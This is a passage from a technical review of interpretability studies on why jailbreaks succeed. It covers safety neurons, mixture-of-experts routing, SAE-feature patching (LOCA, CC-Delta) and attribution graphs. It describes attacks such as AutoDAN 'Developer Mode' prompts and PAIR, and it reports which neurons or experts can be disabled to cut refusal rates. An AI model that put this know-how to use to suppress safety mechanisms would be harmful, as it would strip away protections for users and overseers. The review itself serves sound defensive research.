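An early way to find "safety neurons" compared two models instead of two groups of prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, took a model that had learned to follow instructions and trained it further to prefer harmless answers. The versions from before and after this training then read the same prompts and replies. Each neuron's score is the typical size of the difference between its two activations:

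$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i(t) - a'_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ are the neuron's activations at reply token $t$ before and after the safety training, and $T$ is the number of reply tokens. Squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. A neuron that rises by 1 on half the tokens and falls by 1 on the rest scores 1, although its difference of means is zero.

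Chen and colleagues tested the top neurons by activation patching. At each new token of a reply, they copied these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier model. Copying 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total in the three models tested, recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score on their main test set. Copying the same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect.

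This method finds the neurons that safety training changed, but an attack might get past refusal without affecting them. Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing outcomes by training a classifier to predict, from the neurons' activations at the last prompt token, whether the reply would be harmful. Trained on one benchmark, it averaged 79.4% accuracy on the others. But the requests differed as well as the outcomes, so the classifier may partly have detected dangerous subjects.

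### Successful and failed jailbreaks, layer by layer

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Its software lets a researcher follow both groups through a model, first by layer and then by neuron. The case studies use Llama 3 8B and five kinds of attack, with 100 prompts of each kind for analysis.

They trained a linear probe at each layer on other attack prompts to predict harmfulness. Since all of these prompts are attacks, the label presumably records whether the reply was harmful. If so, the probe's weight vector $w$ points from failed attacks toward successful ones. The refusal direction, by contrast, comes from harmful and harmless requests without any attack. The probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the early layers to 93% in later ones. With AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites prompts automatically, successes and failures looked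 much alike in the early layers and separated in the middle ones.

The choice of neurons doesn't use this contrast. NeuroBreak multiplies each neuron's weights by their gradients on examples of safe replies to attacks, and keeps the neurons with the largest 1% of scores. It then drops any that are also in the top 1% for ordinary text. Two numbers describe each neuron that remains:

$$S_i = \cos(v_i, w), \qquad A_i(x) = m_i(x)\,\frac{v_i \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

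The vector $v_i$ is what neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream per unit of activation, and $m_i(x)$ is its activation on prompt $x$. $S_i$ depends only on the weights, and Zhang and colleagues call it the neuron's "character". $A_i$ is how far the neuron pushes the model toward the harmful side on prompt $x$, and they call it the neuron's "behavior".

A "reversal neuron" pushes away from the harmful side in failed attacks and toward it in successful ones. Because $v_i$ and $w$ are fixed, this can happen only if the activation changes sign. That is possible in Llama because each activation is a product of two terms, and either can be negative. If the fraction in the formula for $A_i$ is −0.2, an activation of 3 contributes −0.6 and an activation of −3 contributes +0.6.

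A security researcher trying out the tool found these neurons by comparing the successful attacks that looked most harmful at the last layer with failed attacks that had looked especially safe in a middle layer. A prompt's position along $w$ is the sum of what all the components write in that direction, so prompts chosen from opposite ends of the scale must differ in some components' contributions.

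He then gave the reversal neurons more weight in fine-tuning, along with earlier neurons that the gradients linked to them. The model became more resistant to all five kinds of attack, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Emphasizing the reversal neurons with a harmful character ($S_i > 0$) caused less over-refusal than emphasizing those with a benign character.

Zhang and colleagues built this preference into a final version of the training, which updates 0.2% of the model's parameters and gave the best overall results of the five methods they compared. Full fine-tuning, another of the five, lowered the model's score on general tasks from 0.61 to 0.58. The most informative comparison is with a version that trained the same candidate neurons but weighted them equally. It did relatively poorly against optimized suffixes, so the extra weighting seems to help. But none of the five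 methods gave extra weight to an equal number of other neurons, so the gain may not depend on the reversals.

### Neurons tested against controls

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter search on ten models that accept images as well as text. To find neurons for text, they compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. They labelled prompts by the model's response to avoid selecting neurons that only detect dangerous subjects, but the two groups still differ in subject. Neither group contains jailbreaks, so the search targets the neurons behind refusal.

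A first screen kept neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 of roughly a million candidates in each model. This screen alone is weak evidence, because about 0.27% of any bell curve lies that far from the average, or about 2,700 in a million.

In the second step, a causal test, Li and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average value on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to open its reply with a refusal. They did the same with 300 control neurons that had not passed the screen. They counted a neuron as confirmed only if changing it lowered the chance of refusal significantly more than changing the controls did, after correcting for the number of tests.

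They then held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched again, for up to three rounds in total. The repetition matters because a network can compensate for a missing part, an effect called self-repair. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the final set.

The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, about 0.01% of the candidates. Holding all the neurons in a set at their harmless averages lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different benchmark. The controls show that the confirmed neurons are individually unusual, but not how their combined effect compares with that of changing a hundred random neurons together, a comparison Chen and colleagues made with their random sets.

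These sets are far smaller than the 20,000 neurons of Chen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to give a model nearly all of its safety training. Li and colleagues counted the neurons that had a detectable effect of their own, and without those neurons, most of their models still kept most of their refusals on the held-out requests.

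When Li and colleagues ran the same search on harmful images, they found far fewer neurons, at most nine in any model. They paired each image with a neutral question so that only the image could reveal the harm. Changing those neurons had no consistent effect on new images. A short list of neurons may therefore describe a model's refusal of harmful text fairly well but its response to harmful images poorly.

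### One neuron, several functions

An activation is a single number, and a neuron with several functions can produce the same number for different reasons. For example, if a neuron responds to both role-play and dangerous subjects and its average is higher in successful attacks, those prompts may contain more role-play, or the model may be detecting more danger. Switching the neuron off (ablation) disturbs both functions, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

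Chen and colleagues found this kind of sharing on a large scale. They repeated their search on models trained for helpfulness instead of harmlessness, and about 15,000 neurons appeared in both results. When they copied these neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Both effects appeared in all three model families. The pattern of activation across many shared neurons distinguishes safe behaviour here, and a high value in one of them is weak evidence of safety.

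The words that a neuron promotes may not reveal its function either. Chen and colleagues looked at which words their top ten or so neurons made more likely. One promoted words related to food, another conjunctions and a third closing brackets, but none promoted words about safety.

Even the direction of a neuron's contribution can be misleading. In another NeuroBreak case study, a researcher disabled the selected neurons that pushed away from the harmful side, and the safety score, which is one minus the ASR, fell from 0.6 to 0.2. Disabling the neurons that pushed toward the harmful side also lowered the score, to 0.5, when it should have raised it. The researcher traced strong gradient links from some of these neurons to later ones and concluded that they help regulate safe behaviour later in the model. The case study has no control with random neurons, so general damage to the model could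 also explain the smaller drop. It less easily explains the larger drop, which came with little loss on general tasks.

Li and colleagues raise a related doubt, that refusal neurons might only make the model say "I cannot" rather than take part in the decision to refuse. They divided the fall in refusals measured by a language-model judge by the fall measured with a list of stock phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across the ten models. At 0.09, a 50-point fall in stock phrases comes with only a 4.5-point fall in actual refusals, so the neurons in that model mostly control wording.

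### Counting how often the router picks an expert

For experts, the usual measurement is how often the router selects them. The router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $R$, which gives one score per expert, and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Rh), \qquad y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_e\,E_e(h)$$

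Here $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $y$ is the output of the whole layer. If $f_e(D)$ is the share of tokens in a set of prompts $D$ for which the router selects expert $e$, the success-failure contrast becomes

$$\Delta_e = f_e(S) - f_e(F)$$

This is the earlier $\Delta_c$ with an activation of either 1 or 0. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and selects 8 per token, so the average expert handles 12.5% of tokens. An expert that handles 30% of the tokens in successful attacks and 18% in failed ones would score 0.12.

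In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. They didn't sort either group by whether the model refused. How often an expert is selected depends on the prompts chosen, so for each group they drew several random samples, listed the most frequently selected experts in each sample, and kept only the experts on every list.

Lai and colleagues assigned to the "safety control" group each expert that was on the stable list for plain requests but not on the one for jailbreaks. They then disabled these experts and measured how often the model refused plain harmful requests. The last column gives the refusal rate for jailbreaks with the experts left on.

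| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal, original | Refusal, experts disabled | Refusal under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The effect is large for so few experts. In Mixtral, disabling two experts reduced refusals by 19.6 points, nearly as much as the jailbreaks did. In Qwen3, disabling 12 of its 6,144 experts had less than half the jailbreaks' effect.

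Lai and colleagues didn't disable random experts for comparison. The closest thing to a control is a version of their method without repeated sampling, which picked 15 experts in Qwen3 and lowered refusals by only 7 points. This makes it less likely that disabling any dozen frequently used experts would have lowered refusals as much as the full method did.

The control group's role is less certain because the selection counts include tokens in the model's reply. An expert could therefore enter the group merely because it helps to write refusals. The heads that Park and colleagues found have the same problem.

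Lai and colleagues also describe the experts on both stable lists as detectors of harmful content. Probes on these experts' outputs separated harmful from harmless requests better than probes on five random experts. But the definition doesn't exclude experts that are just as active on harmless requests, so some may be general-purpose experts whose output also indicates whether a request is harmful.

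### Repairing the experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, sorted prompts by outcome. They paired plain requests with jailbreaks of the same requests, and kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and the jailbreak succeeded. An expert's score is its selection frequency in the jailbreaks minus its selection frequency in the refused requests. Like Yin and colleagues' study of suppressed heads, this study did not compare successful attacks with failed ones.

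Their defence selects the highest-scoring experts, about 10–15% in each layer, and trains only these to refuse the jailbreaks while the router stays fixed. It then trains the router to send jailbreaks along routes similar to those of the refused requests, and repeats both steps.

Liang and colleagues tested three attacks. The first scrambles the request's characters, the second buries the request in nested stories, and the third rewrites it persuasively. Before training, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 47%, 10% and 24% of these attacks, respectively. After training on all three, it gave harmless replies to at least 98% of each, but over-refusal rose from 17% to 24%. In Qwen3, harmless replies rose from less than 10% to 100% on every attack, and over-refusal rose from 5% to 24%.

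Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights in the repaired OLMoE to show that those experts were responsible. The share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they restored the same number of random experts instead. In the opposite test, they moved only the repaired experts into the original model, and harmless replies rose from 10% to 74%.

These tests show where the repair is stored, but they don't show that the same experts had let the attacks through. The training had changed only the selected experts and the router, so restoring those experts was bound to undo much of that training, while most random experts had little or nothing to restore.

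A better control was to train random experts from the start. In OLMoE, this stopped each targeted attack as completely as training the selected experts did, but over-refusal across both models was 22 to 72 points higher with random experts. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which training random experts disturbs the routing and makes the model refuse too broadly. Selecting experts seems to make the repair more precise, but stopping an attack doesn't require finding the experts behind it.

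The location of the selected experts is another reason for caution. In OLMoE, 86–96% of them were in the first four of 16 layers. SAE features in early layers mostly track the input, and scrambled characters or nested stories stand out in the input, so some of the selected experts may be reacting to the attack's wording. But they can't all be specific to one style, because the sets for any two of the three attacks had a Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by all members) of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for random selection.

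### The same experts doing different work

In three mixture-of-experts models, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that refusing and complying continuations of the same harmful request had more similar routing than refusals of different requests. (This is a different team from the one that built NeuroBreak.)

Measurements in *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that routing follows the subject of a request. The paper compares routing using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Rewording requests so that the model would refuse them changed the routing by 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, far less than the difference between coding and translation. Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure differed by 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs.

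If routing mostly follows content, an attack that adds a story or scrambles the text will change which experts run even when it fails. So comparing how often experts are selected requires failed attacks in the same style as the successful ones. But the routing measurements don't rule out a few important experts. The 12 experts that Lai and colleagues disabled are 0.2% of those in Qwen3, and a change in how often they run would hardly affect an average over the whole model.

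An expert can also contribute to an attack's success when its selection doesn't change. Its output $E_e(h)$ depends on the whole vector $h$, while the router reduces that vector to one score per expert. For example, if $h$ has two entries, the router might use only the first while the expert uses both. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) would then go to the same expert with the same weight, but the expert's output could favor a refusal for the first and an answer for the second. The selection contrast would be zero, but comparing the expert's outputs would reveal the difference.

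The repaired models are evidence that this can happen. Liang and colleagues made the repaired OLMoE use the original model's routing while it read an attack, and 94–96% of its replies remained harmless, so its refusals came mainly from what the experts computed. When they ran the same test on a model with all its parameters fine-tuned, harmless replies fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. Much of that model's safety depended on which experts were selected, so either mechanism can control refusal after training.

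Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, directly examined experts' outputs in three models that had received no such repair. Single experts' outputs carried a substantial part of the refusal signal. The team also selected experts by the difference in how often the router activated them for harmful and harmless requests. But these experts influenced refusal significantly more than random experts in only one model, GPT-OSS 20B.

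This may be partly because they counted only the router's first choice for each token. GPT-OSS runs four experts per token and gives the first only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. With all four included, the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared. Marbut and colleagues used only plain requests, so it remains untested whether experts' outputs differ between successful and failed attacks.

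## The case that each successful attack needs its own explanation

The searches for heads, neurons and experts mostly average over many attacks, which can hide the components that make each attack succeed. Suppose 35 attack methods each succeed by suppressing a different feature by 3.5 units. Each of these features then falls by only 0.1 on average. A feature that falls by 0.5 in every attack, perhaps only because the prompts are longer, would rank above all of them.

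Kumar and Ahuja argue that different attacks may succeed by strengthening or suppressing different concepts, and that one attack may work on requests about hacking but not on those about violence. For each successful attack, they therefore look for a short list of activation changes that would have made the model refuse.

Such a list is only useful if people can read it, so this work relies on SAE features. Public databases such as Neuronpedia give many features a short description, usually written by a language model that has seen the texts on which the feature is most active. Heads and neurons rarely have comparable descriptions.

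### How LOCA searches for an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja call their method LOCA, for "local, causal" explanations. It compares a plain request that the model refused with a successful attack that makes the same request.

LOCA patches activations from one prompt into the other, so each token of the attack needs a counterpart in the plain request. When the attack is longer, LOCA repeats the request's tokens until the lengths match. With a 12-token request and a 240-token role-play prompt, each request token corresponds to 20 neighbouring tokens of the attack. The template tokens after the user's message are the same in both prompts and match one to one.

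This matching rule is arbitrary, and Kumar and Ahuja found that matching the message tokens at random worked about as well. They suspect that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry much the same safety-related signal, so it matters little which ones are used. If so, the patches may restore a fairly general signal of harm, which would make the explanation less specific to the attack than it seems.

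For token $i$ of the attack and SAE direction $v$, LOCA's score is

$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\Big]\,\Big[(h_{o,M(i)} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v\Big]$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the attack's activation at that token, $h_{o,M(i)}$ is the activation at the matched token of the plain request, and $p_j$ and $p_o$ are the model's predictions of the first reply token in the two runs. The formula is the same gradient-weighted score, applied to one token and one direction. The first bracket is the gradient of the divergence along $v$, and the second is how far a patch would move the activation along $v$. If the divergence grows by 0.8 per unit and the patch moves the activation by −1.5, the predicted change in the divergence is −1.2.

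With 240 tokens and 125,000 features, there are 30 million candidate patches. LOCA picks the one with the most negative score and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde{h} = h_j - v v^{\top} h_j + v v^{\top} h_o$$

It then recomputes the scores with this patch in place and repeats. Kumar and Ahuja allowed up to 20 patches, which took about seven seconds per attack.

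### Why it helps to change one thing at a time

Kumar and Ahuja took their attacks from the 10,800 that Kirch and colleagues had collected, keeping only those that succeeded on requests the model otherwise refused. They counted refusal as restored when the model's most likely first token matched its first token for the request without the attack.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this took six to eight patches on average in the early layers, and by layer 7 it worked for every attack tested. In Gemma 3 27B, it took about nine patches from layer 36 onwards, but patches in earlier layers often failed. It took about 12 on average in Gemma 2 2B and about 10 in Qwen3 8B.

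Two earlier methods, one of them from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), mostly failed even after 20 patches. Both were designed to find features that matter across a whole prompt, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to choose patches for single tokens. The comparison therefore shows which selection rule works best for LOCA's purpose, but it is weak evidence of whether the earlier methods found the right features for their original purpose.

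An experiment on Gemma 2 2B helps explain the gap. Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two simpler versions that choose every patch at the start. One averages the gradient over all tokens, and the other keeps a separate gradient for each token. The full method did better than both.

Averaging loses information because the same feature can have opposite effects at different tokens. If moving along $v$ raises the divergence by 2 per unit at one token and lowers it by 2 per unit at another, the average is zero, so the method misses the feature at both.

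Choosing all the patches at the start causes a different problem. Suppose the divergence is 5 and the scores predict that each of three patches would lower it by 4. Together they can't lower it by 12, because a divergence is never negative. The three patches may all restore the same signal, in which case the other two add nothing once the first is in place. Recomputing the scores after the first patch would reveal this and identify a different patch to make next.

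The scores are fairly accurate. Over 28,000 patches in Llama, the predicted and actual changes in divergence had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors at layer 3, the earliest layer tested. But choosing the best patch at each step doesn't guarantee the shortest list, so some attacks may need fewer patches than LOCA found.

### One attack, explained at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja worked through one example in detail. The attack, made with AutoDAN, combined a claim that Llama was in a privileged "Developer Mode" with a question about how to acquire firearms illegally. They ran LOCA once at layer 11 and once at layer 3. The table lists the patches in order, with the divergence that remained after each.

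| Layer | Token patched | What the feature usually responds to | Change | Divergence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the template | Harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Closing bracket and full stop, in the attack | Requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric" (from "fabricating"), in the attack | Generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant", in the template | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
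| 3 | Closing bracket and full stop, in the attack | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Another full stop, in the attack | The same feature | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | End-of-message marker, in the template | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

At layer 11, two patches restored refusal. The attack had weakened a feature for harmful requests and strengthened one for requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that "Developer Mode" made the prompt resemble a harmless programming question.

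The layer 3 list is much harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja take its first patch as evidence that the model treated making up information as harmless. But the feature's description shows no clear pattern, so this interpretation comes almost entirely from the word at that position. The last patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made an answer more likely, but it brought refusal back. Kumar and Ahuja say they probably misinterpreted that feature, and that interpreting Llama's early layers was slow and error-prone.

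Even the layer 11 explanation assumes that Neuronpedia's description of a feature also applies to changes along the feature's direction. Neuronpedia describes the texts on which a feature is active, but LOCA changes how far the model's activation extends along the feature's direction. These quantities can differ because SAE directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, an activation of 3 in one feature adds 1.5 along the other's direction, even when the other feature is inactive. LOCA may therefore reduce the activation along the "code" direction in a prompt where the code feature was never active.

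The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a description can correctly predict when a feature is active and still fit unrelated features equally well. It also warns that a patch can produce the expected output through components that don't normally contribute to it. So although the two patches at layer 11 caused a refusal, the attack may not have succeeded by changing those two features.

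### What the short lists leave open

Judging refusal by the first token sometimes fails. Some "Developer Mode" attacks ask for two replies, and the model opens with "I cannot" before giving a harmful answer. Another attack asks for a poem, a prose answer and a limerick, numbered with Roman numerals, so the reply begins with "I" as a refusal would. In these cases the divergence is small from the start, so LOCA has almost nothing to correct. The replies to the plain request and the attack began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma 2 2B.

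Kumar and Ahuja also had a classifier judge complete replies for 50 of the Llama attacks. LOCA left fewer successful attacks than the two earlier methods at every layer, which suggests that the first token is a reasonable guide. However, they ran this check only after all 20 patches, so the finding that six to eight patches are enough still depends on the first token alone.

The larger gap is in the evidence that attacks need separate explanations. LOCA found a short list of features for most attacks, but it could have done so even if every attack worked the same way. To show that the explanations differ, one would have to count how often the same features recur, or apply the patches from one attack to another and see them fail. Kumar and Ahuja report neither test. They also didn't run LOCA on failed attacks, so it is unknown whether the features it patches were already at their normal levels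 in those attacks.

### Features shared by many kinds of harm

Yeo and colleagues looked for features that would explain refusal more generally. They started with the refusal direction, which comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten SAE features whose directions were closest to it. They then estimated how much patching each feature would affect the first word of the reply and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects.

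Patching requires a second run, which used the same request but with the refusal direction removed from the model's activations. The two runs have identical tokens, so no token matching is needed.

The first step mattered, because when Yeo and colleagues ranked all of Gemma's features by the patching estimate alone, the top ones often concerned creativity or programming syntax. They attributed this to the estimate's reliance on a single output token. LOCA also relies on the first token and doesn't restrict its candidates to features near the refusal direction, which may be one reason for the odd entries in its layer 3 list.

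Next they made a separate list of features for each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list. Suppressing these shared features produced more harmful answers than suppressing features specific to one category, even on requests from that category.

The category features still matter, but they seem to act earlier than the shared features. Suppressing the category features cut the activation of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large cut it by 5% and 19%. This suggests that many kinds of harm trigger refusal through a small common set of features.

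Yeo and colleagues then compared successful attacks with failed ones. They took harmful requests disguised as harmless ones from the WildJailbreak dataset, and had GPT-4o reword each to make the harm obvious. They kept the cases in which the model refused the reworded version, and measured how much lower the features' activations were for the disguised version.

| Model | Features | Drop in successful attacks | Drop in failed attacks |
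|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Shared refusal features | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm features | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shared refusal features | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm features | 10% | 5% |

This design combines two of the usual comparisons: refused plain requests with attacks, and successful attacks with failed ones. If disguising a request always lowered a feature by the same amount, the drop would be the same in successful and failed attacks. For the shared refusal features, it was about four times as large in the successful attacks, so the disguise alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

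The result explains less about why those attacks succeeded. Yeo and colleagues had selected the refusal features for their effect on refusal, and these features are most active on the template tokens just before the reply. Low activation there therefore indicates little more than that the model is about to comply. It doesn't identify what in the prompt lowered the activation.

The harm features changed much less in Llama, and another test suggests that information about harm remained available. Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on the model's full activations to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe still classified 97% of successful disguised attacks on Llama as harmful. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some attacks suppress refusal without removing the representation of harm.

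### Features that shift when a wrapper is added

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) also looks for one set of features that would work for many attacks, but uses them for defence. Its method, CC-Delta, compares the same harmful request with and without an attack wrapper. It doesn't use the model's replies, so successful and failed attacks count equally.

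CC-Delta reads only the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both prompts. For feature $f$ and pair $i$, it averages the feature's activation $z$ over those $T$ tokens in each prompt and subtracts:

$$d_f^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_{t,f}^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \tilde{z}_{t,f}^{(i)}, \qquad R_f = \frac{\big|\mathrm{median}_i\, d_f^{(i)}\big|}{\mathrm{std}_i\, d_f^{(i)} + \epsilon}$$

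The tilde marks the wrapped prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $R_f$ resembles the standardized score $\Delta_c/\sigma_c$, but with a median instead of the mean, so a few extreme prompts have less influence.

Ignoring the wrapper's tokens prevents features that respond to its words from dominating the score, but it also means the method can't learn from attacks that only add text after the request. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these attacks leave the activations on the request's tokens unchanged, and every difference is zero.

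Before ranking the features, Assogba and colleagues drop any that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting. They then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each remaining feature tends to change in the same direction across pairs, and correct for the number of features tested.

The ranking strongly favours features that several attacks share. The training data contained 2,020 pairs, divided equally among five wrappers. A feature that changes under only one wrapper stays the same in 80% of the pairs, so its median change and its score are both zero. CC-Delta therefore can't show whether attacks also have mechanisms of their own.

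As a defence, CC-Delta adds the average difference back to the top-ranked features while the model runs. The hardest test was PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. The training data contained no PAIR prompts. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.17 under PAIR without a defence. CC-Delta raised this to 0.32 when no measure of general ability could fall by more than 0.10, and to 0.67 when the limit was 0.25. A similar method that works on raw activations instead of SAE features reached 0.18 at either limit. Gemma 2 9B improved less, from 0.19 to 0.34 at the looser limit.

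Assogba and colleagues argue that this transfer suggests the features are tied to the mechanism of jailbreaks rather than the format of the five wrappers. The transfer does make a pure formatting effect unlikely. But once the features and strength are fixed, CC-Delta amounts to adding one constant vector to the model's activations. A vector that pushes the model toward refusal in general would also work on new attacks, regardless of why they had succeeded.

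The CC-Delta defence often needed tens or hundreds of features, while LOCA needed six to eight. These results are compatible because the two methods do very different tasks. LOCA adjusts chosen tokens in a single prompt and can copy the values from a version that the model refused, whereas CC-Delta has to apply the same shift to prompts it has never seen.

The features are hard to interpret. The top feature responds to text about legal limits on free speech, and others have descriptions involving musicians, health drinks and Java code. All of the top 25 in Llama were less active in the wrapped prompts, and only six were active there at all, so Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often suppress existing features instead of adding new ones.

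The average activations are also suspiciously similar. On the plain requests, the 11 features ranked just below the top one all averaged between 10.7 and 11.2, which would be very unlikely if they represented unrelated concepts. They may all be responding to something simpler, such as the request's position at the start of the message. A wrapper placed before the request would remove that signal whether or not the attack worked.

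### Shared refusal, separate routes to it

An experiment by Ball and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the local view. They subtracted the vector they had computed for each attack type from the model's activations during successful attacks of many types. In Vicuna 13B, an average of 0–13% of these attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. A vector computed from one kind of attack could stop very different kinds, including optimized strings with no readable meaning.

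Attacks might still produce this common effect in different ways. Each of these vectors points from a plain request, which the model usually refuses, to a prompt it often answers. Subtracting any of them therefore pushes the model back toward refusal, even if each attack weakened refusal through a different mechanism.

Studies of refusal itself also find both shared and specific parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores each SAE feature by how much more often it is active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. It finds a core of features shared across the 11 kinds of refusal and a long tail of features that affect the style of the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent.

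Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for a separate small set of features behind each refusal, using 861 harmful requests without attacks. Together, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma search considered many more candidates, so the models aren't directly comparable, but Gemma's total is large enough that the sets could differ a lot between requests. Some of the selected features became active only after others were removed, so a short list can miss features that compensate for one another.

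If attacks take different routes to a shared refusal stage, LOCA's lists should differ most in early layers and become more alike in later ones. The positions of its patches fit this prediction. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message, whose wording varies from attack to attack. By the middle layers, it had shifted toward the template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Kumar and Ahuja's method could directly test whether the features at those positions also become more alike.

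## The case that success is spread over many redundant routes

Kumar and Ahuja could usually restore refusal with a short list of changes, which suggests that each attack depends on a few features. But Wagle and colleagues think a successful attack works through many routes at once, so blocking a few of them makes no difference. Their evidence comes from graphs of the model's computation, one for an attack and one for a harmless prompt.

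### A graph for each prompt

The nodes of these graphs are transcoder features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a whole MLP, reading the MLP's input and predicting its output as a sum of a few features:

$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. An attribution graph joins the features that are active on one prompt. The weight of an edge is the contribution of one feature's activation $a_i$ to the input $u_j$ of a later feature:

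$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i}\, a_i$$

If feature $i$ has an activation of 3, and raising it by 1 raises $u_j$ by 0.2, the edge has a weight of 0.6. The weight of a path is the product of its edge weights, so a path with edge weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.15.

Wagle and colleagues trained transcoders with 4,096 features per layer for Llama 2 7B Chat, and built their main graphs from the first six of the model's 32 layers. They paired each of 30 attacks with a harmless "clean" prompt, matched features between the two graphs by how similar their activations were, and computed four measures of how the graphs differed. The last two columns of the table show how each measure correlated with attack success.

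| Measure | What it captures | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features with no match in the other graph | 0.21 | 0.264 |
| Suppression | Number of clean-prompt features that lose more than half their activation | −0.13 | 0.503 |
| Emergence | Number of features in the attack's graph with no match in the clean one | 0.16 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Average relative change in weight along the clean graph's 20 strongest paths | 0.46 | 0.010 |

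For a single path $p$ with weight $A(p)$, the rerouting score is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{clean}}(p)|}{A_{\text{clean}}(p)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A path whose weight rises from 0.15 to 0.30 scores 1.

### Thirty attacks, four successes

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and only rerouting correlated significantly with success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks route around the safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. With four measures, there is about a 4% chance that at least one would reach rerouting's p-value of 0.010 by luck, so the result is moderate evidence. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.72. Wagle and colleagues write that only this interval excludes zero, but in their table the intervals for graph deviation and suppression narrowly exclude it too, despite p-values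 of 0.26 and 0.50. With so few successes, the intervals are probably not very reliable.

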